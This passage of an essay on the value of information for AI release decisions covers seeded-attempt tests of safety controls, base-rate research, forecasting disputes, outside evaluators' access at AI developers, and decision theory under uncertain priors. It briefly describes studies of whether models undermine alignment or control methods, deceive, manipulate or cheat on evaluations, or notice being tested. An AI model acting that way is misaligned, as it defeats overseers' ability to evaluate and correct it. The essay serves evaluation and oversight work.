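6. Repeat the measurements when a new generation of models arrives, or sooner if one of the systems proves dangerous.

The third step can change the plan even when strong evaluations are available. For the developer with staff for only eight of them, the better plan depends on how many systems it must judge. With 20 systems, using all eight and giving the other twelve the weak evaluation has a net benefit of about 4.5, compared with 3.8 for starting with the base-rate study. With 30 systems, starting with the study is better, with a net benefit of 7.8 compared with 5.1.

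For the fourth step, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many unsafe attempts a firm must plant to test a control. If the control catches 29 out of 29 of these "seeded attempts", the firm can be 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of attempts of that kind. Showing that it stops at least 95% takes 59 out of 59. The firm also needs to examine ordinary traffic to learn how common unsafe attempts are in normal use, because testers choose how many to plant. But if 1% of actions are unsafe, testing the control on ordinary traffic alone would mean examining 7,211 actions for a 95% chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones, so the firm still needs seeded attempts.

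Cutting every evaluation's budget a little is a risky way to save money. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates evaluators who drop the hardest and most expensive tasks when money is short. If they report a weighted share of tasks solved, as most evaluations do in some form, they notice late, and sometimes never, that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The delay disappears if they record each task's difficulty and fit a curve of success against difficulty. Bova's figures also imply that a full evaluation will keep getting more expensive, because doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of running it, and the length of task that AI systems can do was doubling about every seven months.

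### Published calculations

Few people have published a calculation like this for a whole set of risks. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, did so for global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could destroy or severely damage civilisation. Barrett did not want to put a price on human lives at that scale, so he asked how much a funder could spend on research without getting less risk reduction per dollar overall:

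value of research = average of (cost before × reduction after / reduction before − cost after)

"Cost" is the cost of the most cost-effective measure, "reduction" is how much it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe, and "before" and "after" refer to the research. The example compares spending $7.5 billion to track and deflect asteroids with spending $1.8 trillion to store a year's food for everyone on Earth. Perfect information is worth $400 million if the analysis covers only asteroids and comets, and $2 billion if it also covers nuclear war, which stored food would help people survive.

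The fivefold increase supports the argument for reuse, because information about food stores is worth more when it bears on several risks. But Barrett's measure differs from decision value, because it can be positive even when research doesn't change which option is chosen. Without nuclear war, deflecting asteroids had a 99.9% chance of being the most cost-effective option, so research would hardly ever have changed the choice, and its decision value would probably have been far below $400 million. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the research and any budget limit. Barrett advises modeling all the risks roughly at first, then using the value of information to decide which to study in depth.

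Srivastava uses the values of perfect and sample information to help a single firm choose which AI pilot projects to fund. In one example, perfect information is worth $1.14 million, while the sample information from a test with 59 seeded attempts is worth $365,000.

Another example shows why the first step in the procedure comes first. It concerns an AI agent that issues refunds once a person has approved them. A $140,000 pilot would supply information worth $335,000, but the firm's own safety rules would forbid the planned expansion whatever the pilot found, so Srivastava advises redesigning the project before considering a pilot. All the firms and figures are invented, and they show how the rule works rather than how much real pilots are worth.

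*Reliability of AI Agents* has data from a real firm. Its finding that repairs were probably scarcer than information rests on a simple model, in which an evaluation is worth nothing unless the firm can change its repairs in response. Suppose an AI agent has two possible faults, exactly one of them is real and costs 10, and each repair costs 1:

| Repairs the firm can make | Net gain without an evaluation | Net gain with one | Value of the evaluation |
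|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

An evaluation is most useful to a firm that can fix some things but not everything, because it helps the firm choose what to fix. A firm that can fix everything has little need for that help, and a firm that can't fix anything should spend its next dollar on engineers instead.

The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month. By September, it was receiving about 428 fewer interview complaints a month than if they had stayed in proportion to technical complaints. If handling a complaint costs $100, the programme pays for itself as long as it caused at least 18% of that reduction. The data are not enough to tell whether it did, because the firm evaluated the agent throughout and had nothing to compare it with. The paper recommends recording which finding led to each repair and deliberately varying how much evaluation the firm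 does. AI developers could do the same to learn what their own evaluations achieve.

### The dispute over funding forecasts

Forecasting is one way to study the base rate when there are few past cases to count, but its value for money is disputed. The post *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, estimates that funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The critic argues that other causes can point to lives saved from malaria or hens freed from cages, while forecasting has no comparable list of demonstrably better decisions. In the critic's view, funders who make risky bets in the hope of a few big successes should stop funding the ones that fail. The critic also argues that people easily overrate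 forecasting's usefulness because it is an enjoyable game.

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that he shares many of these concerns but is more positive about what forecasting has achieved and could achieve. He says that the institute's research has informed some very important decisions, including AI companies' policies on how to respond as their models become more capable, but that most details are confidential. One example he can discuss is a large funder's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, launched partly because forecasters expected models to master the existing ones soon. He compares the institute to think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. He thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of the billions of dollars that governments and charities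 are spending on AI policy on finding out whose expectations to trust.

The critic distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large sum. Another participant objected that saying a forecast informed a policy does not show that the policy improved. Rosenberg accepts that the public evidence is limited, and says the institute has shown its confidential cases to its funders.

The critic is right to ask for examples of changed decisions. In one of the post's examples, a forecaster corrects a market from 57% to 53%, which matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between the two. Rosenberg's argument about scale is also sound in principle, because many people can reuse a forecast about AI in general. But a forecast that changes nobody's decision is worth nothing however many people read it, so the size of the AI policy budget doesn't by itself show that such forecasts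 are valuable. Outsiders cannot check the confidential cases. A funder could get better evidence by asking decision-makers, before a forecasting study begins, to write down what they would do after each possible result.

### What outside evaluators can now see

The value of an evaluation also depends on what the evaluators can examine. Two leading developers changed their rules on this in late 2026. Under Anthropic's earlier terms, METR had to rely on the company's written risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

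Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the six METR evaluators' findings. However, it can make them remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

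METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

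OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors' access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

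Some of this work could inform decisions about many models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training encourages models to undermine developers' methods for aligning or controlling them. An answer would be relevant to every model trained in the same way, so this is closer to base-rate research than to a test of one system. The team will also look for such behaviour in tests and inside the company, and may publicly describe the limits it worked under.

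Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating. If they find that the evaluations miss a lot, OpenAI will have reason to rely less on every passing result from those evaluations.

Other developers can reuse only what the evaluators are allowed to publish. If a company shares the conclusion but withholds the evidence, a rival cannot judge whether the finding applies to its own models. In the running example, a base-rate study that could serve 15 systems at three companies would then serve only the five at the company that allowed it, and would no longer be worth doing.

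## When does the calculation mislead?

The calculation needs a prior, which is usually what people disagree about. An overconfident prior can make the results badly wrong. The sceptic, for example, was certain that 0.12% of similar systems are dangerous, so they valued both the strong evaluation and a study of the base rate at zero.

Suppose the sceptic now admits a 5% chance that the pessimist's 20% is right. The sceptic's prior rises to 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.1%. Releasing is still the default, with an expected loss of 0.212. The strong evaluation would lower that loss to 0.141, so it is worth about 0.07. A study that settled the base rate would be worth 0.15, because there is a 5% chance that it would lead the sceptic to restrict instead of release, cutting the expected loss from 3.8 to 0.8. If a needless restriction costs $10 million, the evaluation is now worth about $700,000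 and the study $1.5 million.

A smaller doubt affects only the value of the base-rate study. If the sceptic gives the pessimist a 1% chance of being right, settling the base rate is worth 0.03, but the evaluation is worthless until that chance reaches about 2.7%. A pessimist who gives the sceptic a 5% chance of being right would value settling the base rate at 0.05 and the strong evaluation at less than 0.01.

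### Overconfident priors

Few people have good reason to be as sure as the sceptic was. When people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true value, it should fall outside about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that it typically falls outside 20–45% of the time, and that both experts and lay people make this mistake. Weather forecasters do much better, because they forecast many similar events and soon find out whether they were right. People who estimate how many AI systems are dangerous have few comparable cases and may wait years to find out whether they were right.

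A prior that is too narrow usually makes information look less valuable than it is, because someone who thinks surprising findings are very unlikely expects to gain little from a study. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite a general result that when every action's payoff is a linear function of the unknown, the value of information increases with uncertainty, provided that the mean stays the same. Both losses in the release decision are linear in the base rate, so more uncertainty about the base rate, with the same mean, cannot lower the value of learning it.

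The value of evaluating a single system depends only on the mean of the prior. An overconfident developer, whose prior has the right mean but too little spread, will therefore value the evaluation correctly but undervalue base-rate research, which biases the comparison towards evaluation.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter use 382 projections of American energy demand in 1990, made between 1983 and 1987, to show how large the error can be. Perfect information was worth 668 times as much when calculated from the forecasters' actual errors as when calculated from their stated ranges, assuming a bell curve. Without the 67 worst projections, the ratio was still about 15. These ratios are high partly because the loss in this example grows with the square of the error, so a few huge misses dominate the average, whereas in the release decision the loss from an error can't exceed 19.

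### When more doubt lowers the value

Overconfidence can also make information look too valuable. In Hammitt and Shlyakhter's counterexample, an unknown quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between −s and s. One action always yields 0. The other yields 1 minus the square of the unknown, so it does well only near zero. If s is at least √3 (about 1.7), the first action is the default and perfect information is worth 2/(3s). An overconfident analyst who thinks s is 2 when it is 4 would value the information at 0.33 instead of 0.17. With the wider range, the second action is less likely to be the better one, so learning the truth is less likely to change the decision.

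New doubts can also lower the value of information in the release decision if they change the mean. A person who raises their probability that the pessimist is right from 25% to 50% becomes less sure who is right, but the value of settling the base rate falls from 0.732 to 0.488.

Ranking research projects by the value of perfect information can also be a mistake. Hammitt and Shlyakhter consider a regulator deciding whether to ban a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. The risk of cancer depends on how much coffee people drink, how much solvent remains in it and how carcinogenic the solvent is. Perfect information about how carcinogenic the solvent is would be worth four times as much as perfect information about the residue. But residue is much easier to measure, so in their illustration a realistic study of it is worth about a hundred times as much as a realistic study of carcinogenicity.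 Similarly, great uncertainty about the base rate of dangerous AI is a reason to study that rate only if a study could reduce the uncertainty.

### Using a set of priors

People who can't settle on one prior might combine several, but the result depends on the method. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is 10.1%, so a developer with a 5% threshold would restrict. The geometric mean of the two odds gives a probability of 1.7%, so the developer would release. Hammitt and Shlyakhter write that a simple average suits someone who thinks one expert is right but doesn't know which, while a geometric mean suits someone who thinks each expert's estimate is the truth multiplied by a random error. They find no method clearly superior.

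Another possibility is to keep every prior that the evidence allows. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, describes two ways to value information for someone who does this. The first is to repeat the ordinary calculation for each prior and report the lowest and highest values. If the mean could be anything from 0.12% to 20%, and the possible base rates lie within the same limits, the results are:

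| What the developer learns | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| State of this system, exactly | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Base rate, exactly | 0 | 0.74 |
| Result of the strong evaluation | 0 | 0.67 |
| Result of the weak evaluation | 0 | 0.29 |

Finding these ranges requires checking intermediate priors as well as extreme ones. The strong evaluation has no value at a prior of 0.12% or 20%, but a value of 0.67 at 5%.

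Iskandar's second way is to choose a rule for acting on a set of priors, then calculate what the information is worth to someone who follows it. One cautious rule, gamma-maximin, compares the worst expected result of each action. The worst expected loss from releasing is 3.8, if the probability of danger is 20%, and the worst from restricting is 0.999, if the probability is 0.12%, so a cautious developer restricts. Learning the system's state would remove that 0.999 loss. Under any single prior, the same information is worth at most 0.95, so its value to a cautious developer can lie outside the range in the table.

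An evaluation's value can also depend on whether the developer makes a binding plan. A plan to restrict after a flag and release after a pass has a worst expected loss of 0.84, so the strong evaluation is worth 0.16 to a cautious developer who must follow that plan. If the developer can reconsider after a pass, releasing has a worst expected loss of 1.0000 and restricting has a worst expected loss of 0.9997. This developer restricts whatever the result, so the evaluation is worthless. A developer with a single prior would have no reason to abandon the plan.

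### Evidence that widens the range

Free evidence can't have a negative expected value for an ordinary Bayesian, but it can under some rules for sets of priors. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with ten black and ten white marbles, divided in unknown proportions between two urns that hold ten each. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. The chance of drawing black is 50% however the marbles are divided, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1.

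Now suppose someone learns which urn the coin toss selected. Either urn could contain from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black could be anything from 0% to 100%. The range of probabilities widens whatever the person learns, an effect called dilation. A cautious person would then refuse the bet, because its worst expected result would be a loss of 1. Foreseeing this, they would pay up to 1 to avoid finding out which urn it was.

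A release decision can have the same structure. Suppose a developer knows that 4% of systems in a class are dangerous and that half of the class remark during tests that they may be being tested, but doesn't know how these remarks relate to danger. Without checking for remarks, the developer releases the system, with an expected loss of 0.76. After checking, the probability of danger could be anywhere from 0% to 8%, whether or not the system makes such remarks. The worst expected loss is then 1.52 for releasing and 1 for restricting, so a cautious developer restricts in either case. Judged by the original 4%, restricting has an expected loss of 0.96, which is 0.20 more than releasing, so this developer would accept an added loss of up to 0.20 to avoid checking.

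Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld describe a problem similar to the urn example in "Is Ignorance Bliss?" (2008). Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014, originally 2004), consider someone who knows how likely an event is but nothing about how a sign relates to it. After observing the sign, the person can conclude only that the event's probability is between 0% and 100%. If the original probability was close to 0% or 100%, the person would do much better to ignore the sign than to use it under a worst-case rule.

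### Replies to the problem of dilation

Bradley and Steele attribute much of the problem to the cautious rule. They prefer a more permissive one, which rules out an option only if another option does better under every prior in the set. They prove that this rule always allows people to accept free evidence, though it sometimes also allows them to pay to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for sets of priors can do better.

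They also compare a set of priors to a committee whose members each hold one prior. Any member who could place the bet alone would want to know which urn the coin flip selected. But each knows that the whole committee will decide, and that it may use the information differently than they would. The pessimist on the release committee opposed a free evaluation for the same reason.

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) argues that people with sets of priors value evidence in a weaker sense, because they still treat their better-informed future selves as experts. This rebuts the charge that such people don't respect evidence, but they may still pay to avoid it.

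Pedersen and Wheeler (2013), in *Demystifying Dilation*, argue that the most sensational examples of dilation depend on faulty reasoning or badly built models. They also point out that dilation can't occur if the person knows that the event and the evidence are independent. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, show that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more general results are false.

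Using a different rule to update beliefs can prevent dilation in some cases. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) gives an example in which Dempster's rule leaves the range unchanged. But each rule requires the developer to assume something about why information is missing, and the evidence may not support that assumption.

A developer with a single prior would not have this problem. If this developer saw no reason to associate the remarks with either danger or safety, the probability would stay at 4% after checking. The developer would still release the system, so the check would neither help nor harm. A developer who uses a set of priors should find out what the remarks mean before using them in a release decision.

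All these arguments depend on the assumption that learning the evidence doesn't change the outcomes. Bradley and Steele give the example of learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel, which spoils the book. Similarly, if a court would punish a developer more severely for releasing a system after an evaluation flagged it, running the evaluation could leave the developer worse off even if it cost nothing to run. The developer could then have a private reason to avoid evidence that would be useful to the public.

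### Should these probabilities guide policy?

Some critics think governments should not use such probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a well-founded theory or a good forecasting record. They think that forecasts of human extinction from AI have none of these. There are no similar past events to count, and there is no equivalent of the physics that lets scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from small ones.

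A good record on other questions is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

This objection applies directly to the sceptic's 0.12% and the pessimist's 20%, which come from forecasts of existential catastrophe. It is weaker for the base rate of a specific fault in a class of AI systems, because investigators can examine some of those systems. Being unable to measure small probabilities also matters less when the threshold is 5%, since 0.01% and 1% lead to the same decision. It would matter a great deal if releasing a dangerous system were 999 times as bad as a needless restriction, because the threshold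 would then be 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments would restrict people's freedom based on guesses that they can't justify to those people. They don't object to companies using these forecasts for private decisions. A Bayesian would reply that a regulator can't avoid making a judgement. If restricting a safe system has a loss of 1 and permitting a dangerous one has a loss of 19, a regulator who permits a release acts like someone who thinks the probability of danger is below 5%, whether or not the regulator states a number. The calculation could instead account for the demand for justification. If restricting a safe system without good public reasons had a loss of 3 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 3/22, or 13.6%.

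Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Some policies may meet both conditions, but neither releasing nor restricting is the better choice at both 0.12% and 20%.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends adding two other measures to probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that it will land on a star is 1/6, because you know one side has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might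 have stars too. You might put the probability at 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Lohn shows that a single probability can hide such differences. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence both for and against, or hardly any evidence. In theory, the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could have had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it.

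The spread of a probability distribution over possible base rates can represent much of this difference, though Lohn objects that the evidence rarely justifies the structure a distribution imposes.

Belief and plausibility have a similar problem, because they depend on how analysts combine the evidence. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and put their remaining certainty on there being none. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the developer treated these figures as limits on the probability of danger, Dempster's rule would favour release, while Yager's would leave the decision open. Lohn acknowledges that the methods give different results and that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

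Lohn also suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a danger. Their answers would help a developer judge how much the prior might change with further research, even if the developer kept using probabilities.

### What survives without a precise prior

Without a prior, a developer can find the danger threshold and the range of priors in which an evaluation matters, and can reject an evaluation that costs more than it could be worth under any single prior.

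A developer can also test how much a decision depends on the exact prior. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, proposes giving several ranges for a probability and assigning more confidence to the wider ones. A developer might be fairly confident that the probability of danger is between 6% and 8%, and very confident that it is between 2% and 15%. Restricting is better throughout the narrow range but not throughout the wide one. The developer can then see how confident they must be in the narrow range to restrict without further research.

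### Losses while waiting

The basic model assumes that information arrives before either error can do any harm. In practice, a developer has to restrict or release the system while waiting, and either choice may cause losses. Suppose the losses of 1 and 19 build up evenly over a year. A developer with a prior of 7% restricts while waiting, so information can improve the decision only for the rest of the year. If the strong evaluation takes three months, its value falls from 0.571 to 0.43. If a base-rate study takes nine months, its value for this system falls from 0.40 to 0.10, though it may still help with later systems.

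Waiting adds more to the expected loss if the developer takes the wrong action in the meantime. At a prior of 7%, leaving a system on the market during a three-month study adds 0.10. At a prior of 3%, releasing the system has the lower expected loss, so holding it back for three months also adds 0.10. The strong evaluation would still be worth that delay, because it would reduce the expected loss by 0.27 over the rest of the year. If the evaluation took more than about six months, the delay would increase the expected loss by more than the evaluation reduced it.

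Catastrophic harm might occur all at once rather than build up evenly. If most of the danger came in the first few weeks after release, an evaluation that finished later would prevent little of it, so the developer would need to restrict the system first.

### Options between release and restriction

Developers can also release a system in stages, starting with a small group of trusted users. Suppose a limited release provides 60% of the benefits of a full release if the system is safe, and causes a tenth of the damage if it is dangerous. The loss is then 0.4 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. Two thresholds replace the original 5%. The developer should release fully if the probability of danger is below 2.3%, restrict if it is above 24%, and choose the limited release in between.

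At a prior of 7%, the limited release has an expected loss of 0.505, compared with 0.93 for restricting. The new option therefore saves 0.425, slightly more than learning the base rate would have saved without it. It also makes further information less valuable:

| What the developer learns | Value with two options | Value with limited release added |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the weak evaluation | 0.079 | 0 |
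| Base rate, exactly | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Result of the strong evaluation | 0.571 | 0.146 |
| State of this system, exactly | 0.93 | 0.505 |

Hammitt and Shlyakhter's coffee example shows the same effect. If the alternative way of removing caffeine were ten times safer, perfect information about the solvent's risk would be worth less than a tenth as much, because the regulator could ban the solvent with little fear of making a mistake.

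A new option can also make information more valuable. The strong evaluation was worth nothing to the pessimist when there were only two options. If a limited release were also available, the pessimist would choose it by default and restrict only after a flag, so the evaluation would be worth 0.256.

A limited release also lets the developer see how the system behaves in real use before deciding whether to expand access. But trusted users may not give it the tasks that would reveal a danger. The calculation also assumes that access stays limited. If someone stole the system's weights and published them, the damage could be as great as after a full release.
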